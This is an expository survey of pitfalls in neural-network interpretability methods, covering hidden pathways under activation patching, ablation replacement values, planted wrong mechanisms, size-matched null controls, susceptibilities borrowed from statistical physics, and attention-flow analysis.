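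Divergence can be harmless. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *W*, adding a vector *v* with *Wv* = 0 changes nothing downstream, because *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*. But Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A perturbation may disturb a middle layer and cancel out before the output, which is harmless if the claim is about the output but not if it is about that layer.

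The pernicious form activates a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that stays silent on real inputs of the relevant kind but affects the answer once a perturbation switches it on. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with four inputs and three neurons:

$$n_1=\max(0,\;0.75x_1+0.25x_2+0.5x_4-0.5)$$
$$n_2=\max(0,\;x_2-0.5),\qquad n_3=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)$$

The score is the sum of the three neurons, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two real activations. The experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activations of class B:

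| Activation | $x$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

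Both altered activations are now classified as A, as the experimenter hoped. But case 1 relies on the third neuron, which is inactive on all four real activations, while case 2 relies on the first neuron, as a real member of class A does. Someone who records only the classifications would miss this difference.

To confirm the diagnosis, Grant and colleagues move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of real class A activations. The third neuron no longer activates, and the answer no longer flips. The check is weaker than it looks, because the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two real activations, which also has a score of zero. Case 2 would fail the check as well, although it never used the hidden neuron.

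A hidden pathway may also change behaviour only in contexts that nobody tested. In an extended version of the network, with a third class C and a context signal *c*, altered case 1 gives scores of 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and *c* − 0.5 for C. Ties go to A, so the answer is C only if *c* exceeds 0.75. Without the perturbation, the score for C is *c* − 1, and the answer is C only if *c* exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only low values of *c* would miss this change.

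### Choosing a replacement value

The problem is best known from ablation, where the experimenter has to replace the component's value with another. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson separate two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the effect of the inserted value, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or give the network contradictory information that did not occur in training.

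Zero, mean and resample ablation all insert a value that carries no information about the current input. They therefore delete equally much, and any difference in damage between them comes from spoofing. To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_X\big[L\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)\big]$$

$M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_A(X,a)$ is the prediction with component *A* fixed at *a*, and *L* is the loss, which measures how far apart the two predictions are. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant *a*, because a replacement that varies among several constants has the average of their losses, which is never below the loss of the best one.

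Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. Their reference was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with the output it produces on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
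|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation comes from the inserted zeros. Mean ablation is better, but two thirds of its damage still comes from the inserted mean. The methods also rank the importance of components differently, and zero ablation's ranking is furthest from the counterfactual one.

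Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance, but it doesn't keep that constant close to the component's real outputs. The search could in principle settle on a value that works through a hidden pathway. Counterfactual ablation avoids this by inserting real outputs from very similar sentences, but it needs a suitable matching sentence for every prompt, which isn't available in many tasks.

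### Dormant pathways in subspace patching

An intervention can also succeed by a route that the network does not use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens when researchers patch one direction of an activation instead of the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, work through the toy network from that paper, which has three internal coordinates. Raising the input by 1 changes them by (1, 0, 1), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the input's whole effect, which is 1, passes through the third coordinate. The first coordinate is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant, because the output depends on it but the input never changes it.

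Suppose we now patch along the diagonal between the first two coordinates. The patch moves the state by (0.5, 0.5, 0), the component of the change (1, 0, 1) along this diagonal. The output rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1, exactly as if the input had changed. The patch reproduces the correct effect without changing the third coordinate, which normally carries it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Patching one direction in an MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer raised it by 8%. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful, and disputed how often these cases arise in practice. Neither side could settle this by studying a trained model, because nobody knows in advance which successful patches use the model's normal route.

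### Planting the wrong mechanism

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) makes the question testable by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway has 24 units that compute max(0, *u*·*x* − *b*), where *x* is the input to a later MLP layer, *u* is a chosen direction and *b* is slightly above the largest value of *u*·*x* on any test prompt. The units therefore output zero on every test prompt and don't change the model's answers unless an intervention raises *u*·*x* above *b*.

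Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and choosing "is" or "are". When an intervention succeeded, they switched the pathway off and ran the intervention again. If the answer flipped back, they labeled the intervention as having worked through the wrong mechanism.

Distance from real activations, the obvious warning sign, was a poor way to tell successes through a planted pathway from genuine ones. Ranking successes by the distance from the altered activation to the nearest real one gave a ROC-AUC no higher than 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task it was 0.21 to 0.46, which is below chance, so successes through the planted pathway tended to lie closer to real activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking perturbation is enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route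 often takes a larger one.

Their own test looks at later layers instead. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of its activity in normal runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the intervention with every neuron held inside its range and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears:

$$\text{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;\text{sign}(LD)\,(LD-LD_{\text{held}})\big)}{\text{median}\,|LD|}$$

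*LD* is the logit difference between the two answers after the intervention, $LD_{\text{held}}$ is the same difference with the neurons held, and the denominator is the typical size of the logit difference in normal runs. This score had a ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 for three of the four kinds of pathway. Liu and Chen treat these three as a sanity check, because such pathways drive individual neurons outside their normal range, which is what the test detects. The fourth kind spreads its signal over 128 neurons and keeps each one inside its normal range, so only the combination is abnormal. For this kind, the ROC-AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version of the score that also compares combinations did better on some tasks but no better than chance on others.

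Training the perturbation makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with one of the three detectable kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes drew more than half of their margin from the pathway. When they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, it still succeeded on 8 to 26% of examples, mostly through the planted units. Rewarding an optimizer only for the right answer does not favor solutions that use the network's own mechanism. In GPT-2 small, penalizing abnormal activity in later layers cut the pathway's share of unrestricted DAS successes from nearly all to under 5%. But when the genuine directions were also barred, the pathway still accounted for 92 to 100% of the remaining successes.

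None of this shows how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended on neurons outside their normal range. Restricted DAS often succeeded in Pythia-6.9B when Liu and Chen barred it from only two directions, yet none of its 2,232 successes depended on such neurons. That favours Wu and colleagues, since the genuine signal may extend beyond the excluded directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the restricted successes on "is" and "are" did depend on out-of-range neurons. The test would also have missed almost all pathways of the subtler kind, which keep neurons within their normal range. Among planted cases, it detected at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes of this kind, compared with 80 to 94% of those that drove neurons out of range.

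### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz investigated why patching a single direction learned by DAS often changes the output more than patching the whole activation that contains it. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. Researchers have tended to interpret such scores as a sign that DAS isolates the concept more cleanly.

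Let Δ be the difference between the activations on two inputs, and *w* the gradient of the output. To first order, patching the whole activation changes the output by *w*·Δ, and patching along a direction *d* of length 1 changes it by (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ). The effects along any full set of perpendicular directions add up to *w*·Δ. Patching along one direction can therefore change the output more than patching the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

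Take Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and *w* has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The better-scoring direction gains its extra 0.207 by moving the second coordinate, which the change of input leaves alone. In general, if θ is the angle between Δ and *w*, then

$$\frac{\text{largest effect of one direction}}{\text{effect of the whole}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

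In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, a single direction can have up to about 3.3 times the effect of the whole.

DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps rewarding a stronger preference for the new answer, so it tends towards this maximum. Just before the output, its effect exceeded that of the whole activation in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole activation's, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then repeated the training from the same starting directions with a loss that targeted the whole activation's effect instead of the largest possible one. The learned effects were a median of 3% from that target. This removed most of the excess, which is strong evidence that the original loss had produced it.

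Patching the DAS direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places inside six small models. In one example, the word "cherished" in a film review changes between inputs. At that word in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation produced 9% of the effect of changing the entire review, while patching the DAS direction produced 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention weights at their original values, the DAS effect fell by 89%. Patching the learned direction had made later positions attend to the word more than they do when the input actually changes.

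Comparing effect sizes cannot catch every wrong mechanism. In the toy network with the dormant coordinate, the patched direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. The comparison could also reject a residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful to the IOI computation, because patching it lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole vector.

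### Fragile places

A response may also have little to do with what the component computes, because some points in a network are so sensitive that any disturbance of the same size would do as much damage. Kousar and Zia (2026) tested for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They studied a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence step by step while updating an internal state.

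Mean ablation of a block with output *x* is equivalent to adding $\bar x - x$ to the residual stream, where $\bar x$ is the average output. For each block, Kousar and Zia also ran size-matched nulls. They kept the block's real output and added the entries of $\bar x - x$ in shuffled order or with random signs. These perturbations have the same length as the real one and enter at the same place, but no longer correspond to what the block computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the null, the content of the block's output matters.

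In the smallest model, the first attention block of the third stage was the most important by ordinary ablation. Removing it lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points. Shuffled versions of the same perturbation lowered accuracy by 1.29 points on average, and versions with random signs lowered it by 1.35. The ablation therefore gives no evidence that this block's particular output matters more than that of other blocks. Its high rank comes from its position and the size of the perturbation. Averaged over all 12 blocks, real and shuffled damage differed by 0.016 points, and removing the block did significantly more damage than its null in only one case.

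The test can detect an effect of content when there is one. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, real ablation did significantly more damage than the null in five of 12 layers, by up to 4.2 points. Part of the contrast with MambaVision is due to scale, though, because removing a block does 2.10 points of damage on average in DeiT-Small and only 0.34 in the MambaVision model. Relative to damage, the content effect in MambaVision was about as large as in a third model, Swin-T. Shuffling can also be too harsh. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it did 10.1 points of damage and real ablation only 1.4, possibly because shuffling moves large values to places that normally hold small ones. The version with random signs keeps every value's size in place, and it led to the same conclusion in MambaVision.

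Joint ablations need such nulls too. Removing all six attention blocks of the small model lowered performance by 20.58 points, almost seven times the sum of the separate losses. Shuffling each block independently lowered it by only 4.22 points, but this also destroys the alignment that lets the perturbations add up in the residual stream. An aligned null, which applies the same shuffle to all blocks in a stage, lowered it by 7.81 points, so most of the group's effect depends on content. But of the four neighbouring pairs with the strongest interactions, only one interacted significantly more than its aligned null. Two disturbances of that size can thus produce a positive interaction whatever the components compute. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used matched sets of wrong heads to guard against a similar mistake.

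### Three maps of one failure

Even a real and specific effect may not answer the researchers' question. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) asked which layers are responsible when typos and similar errors make a language model fail. They measured responsibility in three ways. Sensitivity is how far the errors turn a layer's average activation away from its clean direction. Causality is the share of failures that disappear when the researchers restore the clean activation at that layer. Repair is the gain in accuracy from training an adapter, a small add-on, in a window of five layers.

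The three maps disagreed. Labiosa and colleagues trusted the causal map only where restoring all layers at once recovered at least 80% of the failures. Two of their five main models, Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, met this standard. In both, restoration tended to help least in the layers that the errors moved most, with rank correlations of −0.72 to −0.88. In Phi-3.5, restoration worked best in layers 1 to 8, while failed and successful examples differed most in layers 28 to 32.

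Adapters in the early layers that patching had identified did more harm than good on school mathematics problems. Labiosa and colleagues explain that an early adapter changes what every later layer receives, even on clean inputs that the model already handled well. In the four models they measured, the earliest adapters caused the largest disturbance. The harm was much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

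Neighbouring layers behave alike, so each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations. This is better evidence that the disagreement exists than of how strong it is. It is enough to show that a large response in one place does not establish that the cause is there, and that a place where restoration works may be a poor place to make a repair.

The way the output is scored can also mislead. Labiosa and colleagues at first believed one of their training methods raised accuracy by 7.3 points, but their test had cut off the model's reasoning too early and scored unfinished answers as empty. When allowed to finish, the same trained model did 3.5 points worse than the comparison. In MambaVision, freezing the parameters that let the Mamba blocks adapt to each image lowered accuracy but raised the average log-probability of the right answer, because the model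 became more confident overall. The choice of metric therefore determines whether the perturbation appears to help or hurt.

### Lesions in a known machine

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip whose design is fully known. They simulated the MOS 6502, used in early home computers and game consoles, down to its roughly 3,500 transistors. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it and disabled one transistor at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games.

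Each transistor takes part in elementary operations, such as adding two binary digits, that are not specific to any game. Games differ in which of these operations they need, so removing a transistor can stop one game and not another. A researcher who did not know the chip might call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" if removing it stopped only that game. The lesions revealed real dependencies, since the game did fail without the transistor, but the failure does not show what the transistor does. Testing more games could remove transistors from the Donkey Kong list but never add one, so the apparent specialization depends partly on how few games the experimenters tried.

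### Controls

Each of these failures calls for its own control:

| Control | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Repeat the ablation with another replacement value, such as the output on a closely matched input | Damage that comes from the inserted value |
| Repeat the intervention in varied contexts | Changes in behaviour that stay dormant in the original test |
| Hold later neurons within their normal ranges | Success through neurons that the intervention drives out of range |
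| Patch the whole activation at the same place | A learned direction with an effect that the network does not produce there |
| Add size-matched nulls, aligned with each other when several components are involved | Damage that any disturbance at a fragile place would cause |
| Use a second measure and read some of the raw outputs | Changes in confidence or scoring errors that look like changes in ability |
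| Test more tasks than the one under study | A general operation that looks like a specialized one |
| Plant a known effect and check that the method finds it | A negative result from a test that could not have found anything |

A single shuffle is not enough for a reliable null. With one shuffle, the first block of Swin-T seemed to have a content effect of 1.65 points, but with ten the effect shrank to 0.32. The strength of the intervention also affects the result. Asiaee compared a small image classifier with a pruned version of itself by swapping internal values between inputs in both. The two agreed in 99.0% of cases when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

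Researchers who scan many components and report the strongest also need to correct for having had many chances to find a large effect. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of components. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this raises the number of cases needed per head to 1,732, from the 738 given earlier for a single score.

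## Susceptibilities: linear response borrowed from physics

Many of the artefacts in the previous section arose because the experimenter pushed the network into an unusual state. Physicists can sometimes predict a system's response without perturbing it. For example, they can calculate how a magnet would respond to a weak field from how it fluctuates without one. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same calculation to language models. It calculates the response to a change in the training data, whereas the Jacobian describes how activations respond to other activations.

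### A magnet in a weak field

The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins that point up (+1) or down (−1), in which neighbouring spins have less energy when they agree. At inverse temperature β, a state with energy *E* has a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, so a cold magnet (large β) spends most of its time in low-energy states. The magnetization *M* is the sum of the spins. A field of strength *h* lowers the energy of each state by *hM*, which favours states with more spins pointing up. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average magnetization rises with the field:

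$$\chi_{\text{mag}} = \frac{d\langle M\rangle}{dh}\bigg|_{h=0} = \beta\,\text{Var}(M)$$

The variance on the right comes from the magnet's fluctuations without a field. If the field acts on one part of the magnet and the experimenter measures another, the covariance of the two parts replaces the variance.

For example, two spins at β = 1 might have an energy of −1 when they agree and +1 when they disagree. Without a field they agree 88% of the time, so their covariance is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. A field of 0.01 on the first spin should raise the average of the second by 0.0076, and an exact calculation with the field included gives the same number.

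Physicists often call this link the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the more precise name, the static fluctuation–response relation.

### The neural version

Each quantity in the magnet has a counterpart in the network:

| Magnet | Network |
|---|---|
| State of the spins | Setting of the weights, *w* |
| Energy | Loss *L*(*w*), the average prediction error on the training data |
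| Field of strength *h* | Shift of a share *h* of the training data towards another kind of data |
| Magnetization | Rise in the loss when only the weights of component *C* vary |
| Inverse temperature β | *nβ*, a number that the experimenter chooses |

The weights vary at random around their trained values *w*\*, with probability

$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big(-n\beta L(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big)$$

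The first term makes weights with a high loss unlikely. The second, whose strength is γ, keeps the weights near *w*\*. The component-level measurement is $\phi_C(w)=L(w)-L(w^*)$, with all weights outside *C* held at their trained values. If $\ell_{xy}(w)$ is the loss on predicting token *y* after context *x*, the susceptibility of *C* to that sequence is

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\text{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big]$$

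The formula follows from giving the sequence an extra share *h* of the training data, which changes the loss to $L+h(\ell_{xy}-L)$. Differentiating the average of $\phi_C$ with respect to *h* gives −*nβ* times the covariance, and Baker and colleagues divide this by *nβ*. The minus sign appears because extra data raise the loss of weights that predict those data badly, whereas a field in physics lowers the energy of the states it favours.

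Suppose the sampler finds four equally likely settings of a head's weights, which raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The variance of these numbers is 0.0125. Four sequences might behave as follows:

| Sequence | Change in its own loss at the four settings | χ |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0 |
| Depends strongly on the head | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.0125 |
| Depends weakly on the head | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | +0.00625 |
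| Easier to predict without the head | −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 | +0.025 |

Baker and colleagues call a negative susceptibility "expression", meaning that the head helps to predict the sequence, and a positive one "suppression". The third row shows that these labels can mislead. The head helps with this sequence too, but less than with a typical one, so its susceptibility is positive. Susceptibilities average to zero over the training data, so their sign only compares a sequence with the average.

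A susceptibility can also be zero when the loss on a sequence depends on the head. For example, moving the head's weights in one direction might raise the sequence's loss by 0.3 relative to the average loss, and moving them the opposite way might lower it by 0.3. If both moves raise the average loss equally, the covariance is zero. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) derive the general rule that when the average loss is exactly quadratic, the leading term depends only on the curvature of the sequence's loss, not on its slope.

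### Grouping heads by their responses

Baker and colleagues collect the susceptibilities in a response matrix, with a row for each sequence and a column for each head. Principal component analysis then splits the matrix into patterns, each of which pairs a set of weights on the sequences with a set of weights on the heads. A matrix with four sequences and four heads shows how this works:

| Sequence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
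|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| R | −5 | −5 | −3 | −3 |
| S | −3 | −3 | −5 | −5 |

Every row is the sum of a uniform response, which is 4 or −4 for every head, and a contrast, which adds 1 or −1 to heads 1 and 2 and the opposite to heads 3 and 4. The uniform response accounts for 94% of the variance and the contrast for 6%, but only the contrast divides the heads into groups. Baker and colleagues call the search for such groups structural inference. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the "guilt-by-association" reasoning of biologists, who group genes whose activity rises and falls together.

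### A model with 3 million parameters

The first test used a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Earlier work had already identified its induction circuit, which consists of induction heads 1.6 and 1.7, previous-token heads 0.1 and 0.4, and head 0.5, which attends to the current token. Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, patents and emails, and analysed the two layers separately.

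The first component weighted all heads almost equally and explained 95.3% of the variance in layer 0 and 99.1% in layer 1. It separated word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets from spaces and the beginnings of words. The second explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but its weights were positive for all five heads of the known induction circuit and negative for the other 11 heads. It contrasted word endings with induction patterns, which are pairs of tokens that repeat an earlier pair. The result held in four models trained from different random starting points. The third component was a looser match, because it gave positive weights to three heads that ablations had linked to closing brackets but also to other heads.

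Part of the large uniform component may come from how Baker and colleagues estimate the covariance. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of two averages. They compute the average of the product while varying only the head's weights, but they take the average excess loss in the second term from samples in which all the network's weights vary. That average excess loss is the same for every head, so it adds a shared pattern to all the columns. When all the weights vary, the loss probably rises most on sequences that the intact model predicts easily, such as word endings and repeats, which would give them the positive values in the first component.

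This would also explain why some susceptibilities have an unexpected sign. On induction patterns in patent texts, the susceptibilities of induction head 1.6 shift upwards, which taken literally means that the head suppresses the pattern it is known to complete. The head appears to support the pattern only in the second component, after the analysis separates out the uniform response.

The susceptibilities of single tokens do not follow the usual measures of a head's effect. For two heads on two datasets, they had almost no correlation with the rise in loss after zero ablation and no consistent relation to the head's direct effect on the logits. Baker and colleagues conclude that susceptibilities add information that ablation does not provide. The same result means that ablation supports the grouping of the heads but not the individual susceptibility values.

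### Hundreds of patterns in Pythia-14M

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. It compares the method to spectroscopy, in which chemists infer a molecule's structure from the frequencies of light it absorbs. The paper measures 780,000 sequences and groups those with similar responses across the heads, so its clusters consist of sequences rather than components.

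They found 510 clusters. Many of them separate different uses of the same token. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics fall in different clusters. Others group different tokens with the same function, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject.

There was no known circuit to check against, so Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature. Neither a match nor a miss is decisive, because the clusters and features come from different models, and each sequence belongs to at most one cluster but can activate many features. The clusters also stayed together when they recomputed the responses with larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. Since all these models learned from the same data, the clusters may reflect patterns in the text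 more than the parts of any one network.

### Testing the predicted response

A susceptibility predicts what would happen if the training data changed, and researchers can test this by retraining. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the second component of the 3-million-parameter model to select tokens tied to the induction circuit. They gave these tokens 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight and trained four models at each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier, and the models with a weight of 4 often had three, compared with one or sometimes two normally. The experiment confirms that the component had picked out the relevant tokens, although it is unsurprising that a model fails to learn repetition when its training ignores repeated tokens.

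A second experiment tested the theory more severely. Small transformers learned to judge strings of brackets from examples that fitted two rules equally well: correct nesting, and equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should make one of the solutions more complex, meaning that the data constrain its weights more tightly. According to the theory, training should then favour the other solution.

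Adding almost nested strings had the predicted effect, and all 100 retrained models learned the counting rule. Adding strings with almost equal counts also shifted the models in the predicted direction, but not for the predicted reason. On test strings where the rules disagree, average accuracy scored by the nesting rule rose from 31% to 50%. The calculation had predicted that the added strings would make the counting solution more complex, but both solutions became simpler, the nested one more so. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for linear response.

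### What plays equilibrium and temperature

A magnet fluctuates by itself, and its probabilities describe a real equilibrium with its surroundings. A trained network's weights stay fixed, so the sampler has to create the fluctuations. The covariance formula is exact for the distribution *p*(*w*), but ordinary training does not draw weights from that distribution. Wang and Murfet call it a hypothesis that training finds the solutions such a distribution favours. Some learning systems never reach an equilibrium. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) analyses one that, without regularization, enters a regime where the susceptibility is no longer well defined.

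A magnet's temperature can be measured with a thermometer, but researchers choose *nβ* as a setting of the analysis. Baker and colleagues used *nβ* = 30 and γ = 300. An Ising simulation by Elliott and Murfet shows how much such a choice can matter. They divided a 20-by-20 grid of spins with a wall that had a single gap, and calculated the response to a field on one spin in the left half. At β ≈ 0.35, the left half responded more than 25 times as strongly as the right. Near β = 0.44, where correlations extend across the whole grid, the two halves responded about equally, so the response did not reveal the wall.

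The same simulation shows how a sampler can fail. At still lower temperatures, the true covariances are large because nearly all the spins point up in some states and down in others. The simulated magnet got stuck in one of these arrangements, so the measured covariances dropped sharply. Researchers studying neural networks deliberately keep the sampler near one solution, so their results describe only that solution's neighbourhood.

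For networks, the usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly takes a small step to reduce the loss and adds random noise. Baker and colleagues say that the quality of this sampling is their main limitation and that the effect of its settings is poorly understood. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested SGLD on Pythia-1B. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they pulled the weights back strongly enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull, not the loss. They were estimating how tightly the data constrain each component rather than susceptibilities, but both calculations use the same kind of samples. In a much larger model than the one Baker and colleagues studied,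 the fluctuations used to compute susceptibilities may therefore not stay near the trained weights.

### Responding together is not acting on each other

Heads 1.6 and 1.7 of the small model respond similarly, including to repeated text, but they cannot affect each other within a forward pass because they are in the same layer. The response matrix relates heads to data, so two heads with similar columns are sensitive to some of the same sequences. One head may act on the other, both may depend on a third component, or they may do similar jobs independently. Even a covariance between two components would not show which one influences the other, because covariance is symmetric.

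Elliott and Murfet divided another magnetic grid into three regions, A, B and C, with a wall between B and C and open borders from both to A. Near the critical temperature, spins in B and C had covariances of 11 to 16 with the magnetization of A, but only 0 to 1 with the magnetization of each other's region. Someone who saw only that B and C both respond with A might infer a link between them that hardly exists. The matrix here includes the direct comparison of B with C, but the network version has no entries for pairs of components.

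Susceptibilities can also miss couplings, because the sampler varies the weights of one head at a time. In Pythia-1B, the eight heads of the first layer can largely replace one another when the model matches brackets. Ji and colleagues measured how sharply the loss rises when each head's weights vary alone, then summed the results across heads. Over training, changes in this sum correlated with changes in the summed damage from ablating the heads separately (0.71), but not with changes in the damage from ablating them together (0.03).

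To detect such dependencies, they varied the outputs of two components at once and measured the part of the response that neither change produced alone. This measure correlated only weakly with the interactions found by joint ablation (median 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the bracket circuit and 0.05 for control pairs).

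## Where pictures of flow, pressure and waves mislead

The magnetic analogy comes with an equation that researchers can test by retraining a model. Most other physical analogies for neural networks are less precise. People say that information flows through a network, that a blocked signal takes another channel, or that a disturbance spreads like a wave. Each is an argument that a transformer should obey a physical system's laws because it resembles that system in one respect.

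| Picture | Law it imports | Where a transformer comes closest |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid in pipes | Conservation: what enters one pipe is not in another | The attention weights of a head sum to one |
| Pressure | Closing one channel pushes more through the others | All readers at a position share one normalization |
| Springs, connected vessels | Effects add up, and each part acts on the other | The residual stream is a sum |
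| Waves, dynamical systems | The same rule applies at every moment | Text generation, which reuses the same weights for each token |

### Reading uses nothing up

If 10 litres of water a minute reach a junction and one pipe takes 6, the other gets 4. Signals in the residual stream are not conserved this way. Suppose a head adds the vector (3, 0) to the stream and three later components each read the first coordinate. Each receives 3, and the 3 is still there for the next layer. If another head then adds (−3, 0), the two writes cancel and all later readers receive 0, even though nothing has leaked out.

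The direct contributions to a logit add up to the logit once the normalization factor is fixed. But contributions can be negative, so they are not shares of a fixed supply. If two components contribute +5 and −4, the logit is 1, and removing the second would raise it to 5 if nothing else changed.

### Attention as a network of pipes

Attention looks more like plumbing because a head's weights sum to one. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, used this to trace a prediction back to individual words. In higher layers, each position already holds a mixture of several words, so an attention weight on a position isn't a weight on the word at that position. They averaged the heads in each layer, gave half the weight to the residual connection, and traced the weights back to the input in two ways. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds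 up the paths. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest flow the pipes could carry between the output position and a word. At every position in between, the flow in must equal the flow out.

For example, suppose the output position attends to two middle positions with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The first attends to the words X and Y with weights 0.5 and 0.5, and the second with weights 0.9 and 0.1.

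| Word | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Y | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |

A path's narrowest pipe limits its flow. The two flows add up to more than one because the method computes each word's maximum flow separately.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" token, measured the change in the probability of the right answer, and correlated these effects with the attention scores:

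| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The plumbing picture predicts the effects of an intervention here, and from the second layer up it does so much better than raw attention. It worked less well in a DistilBERT model trained to judge sentiment, where no method's correlation with input gradients exceeded 0.14 in the layers Abnar and Zuidema report. They urge caution because the approach makes many simplifying assumptions.

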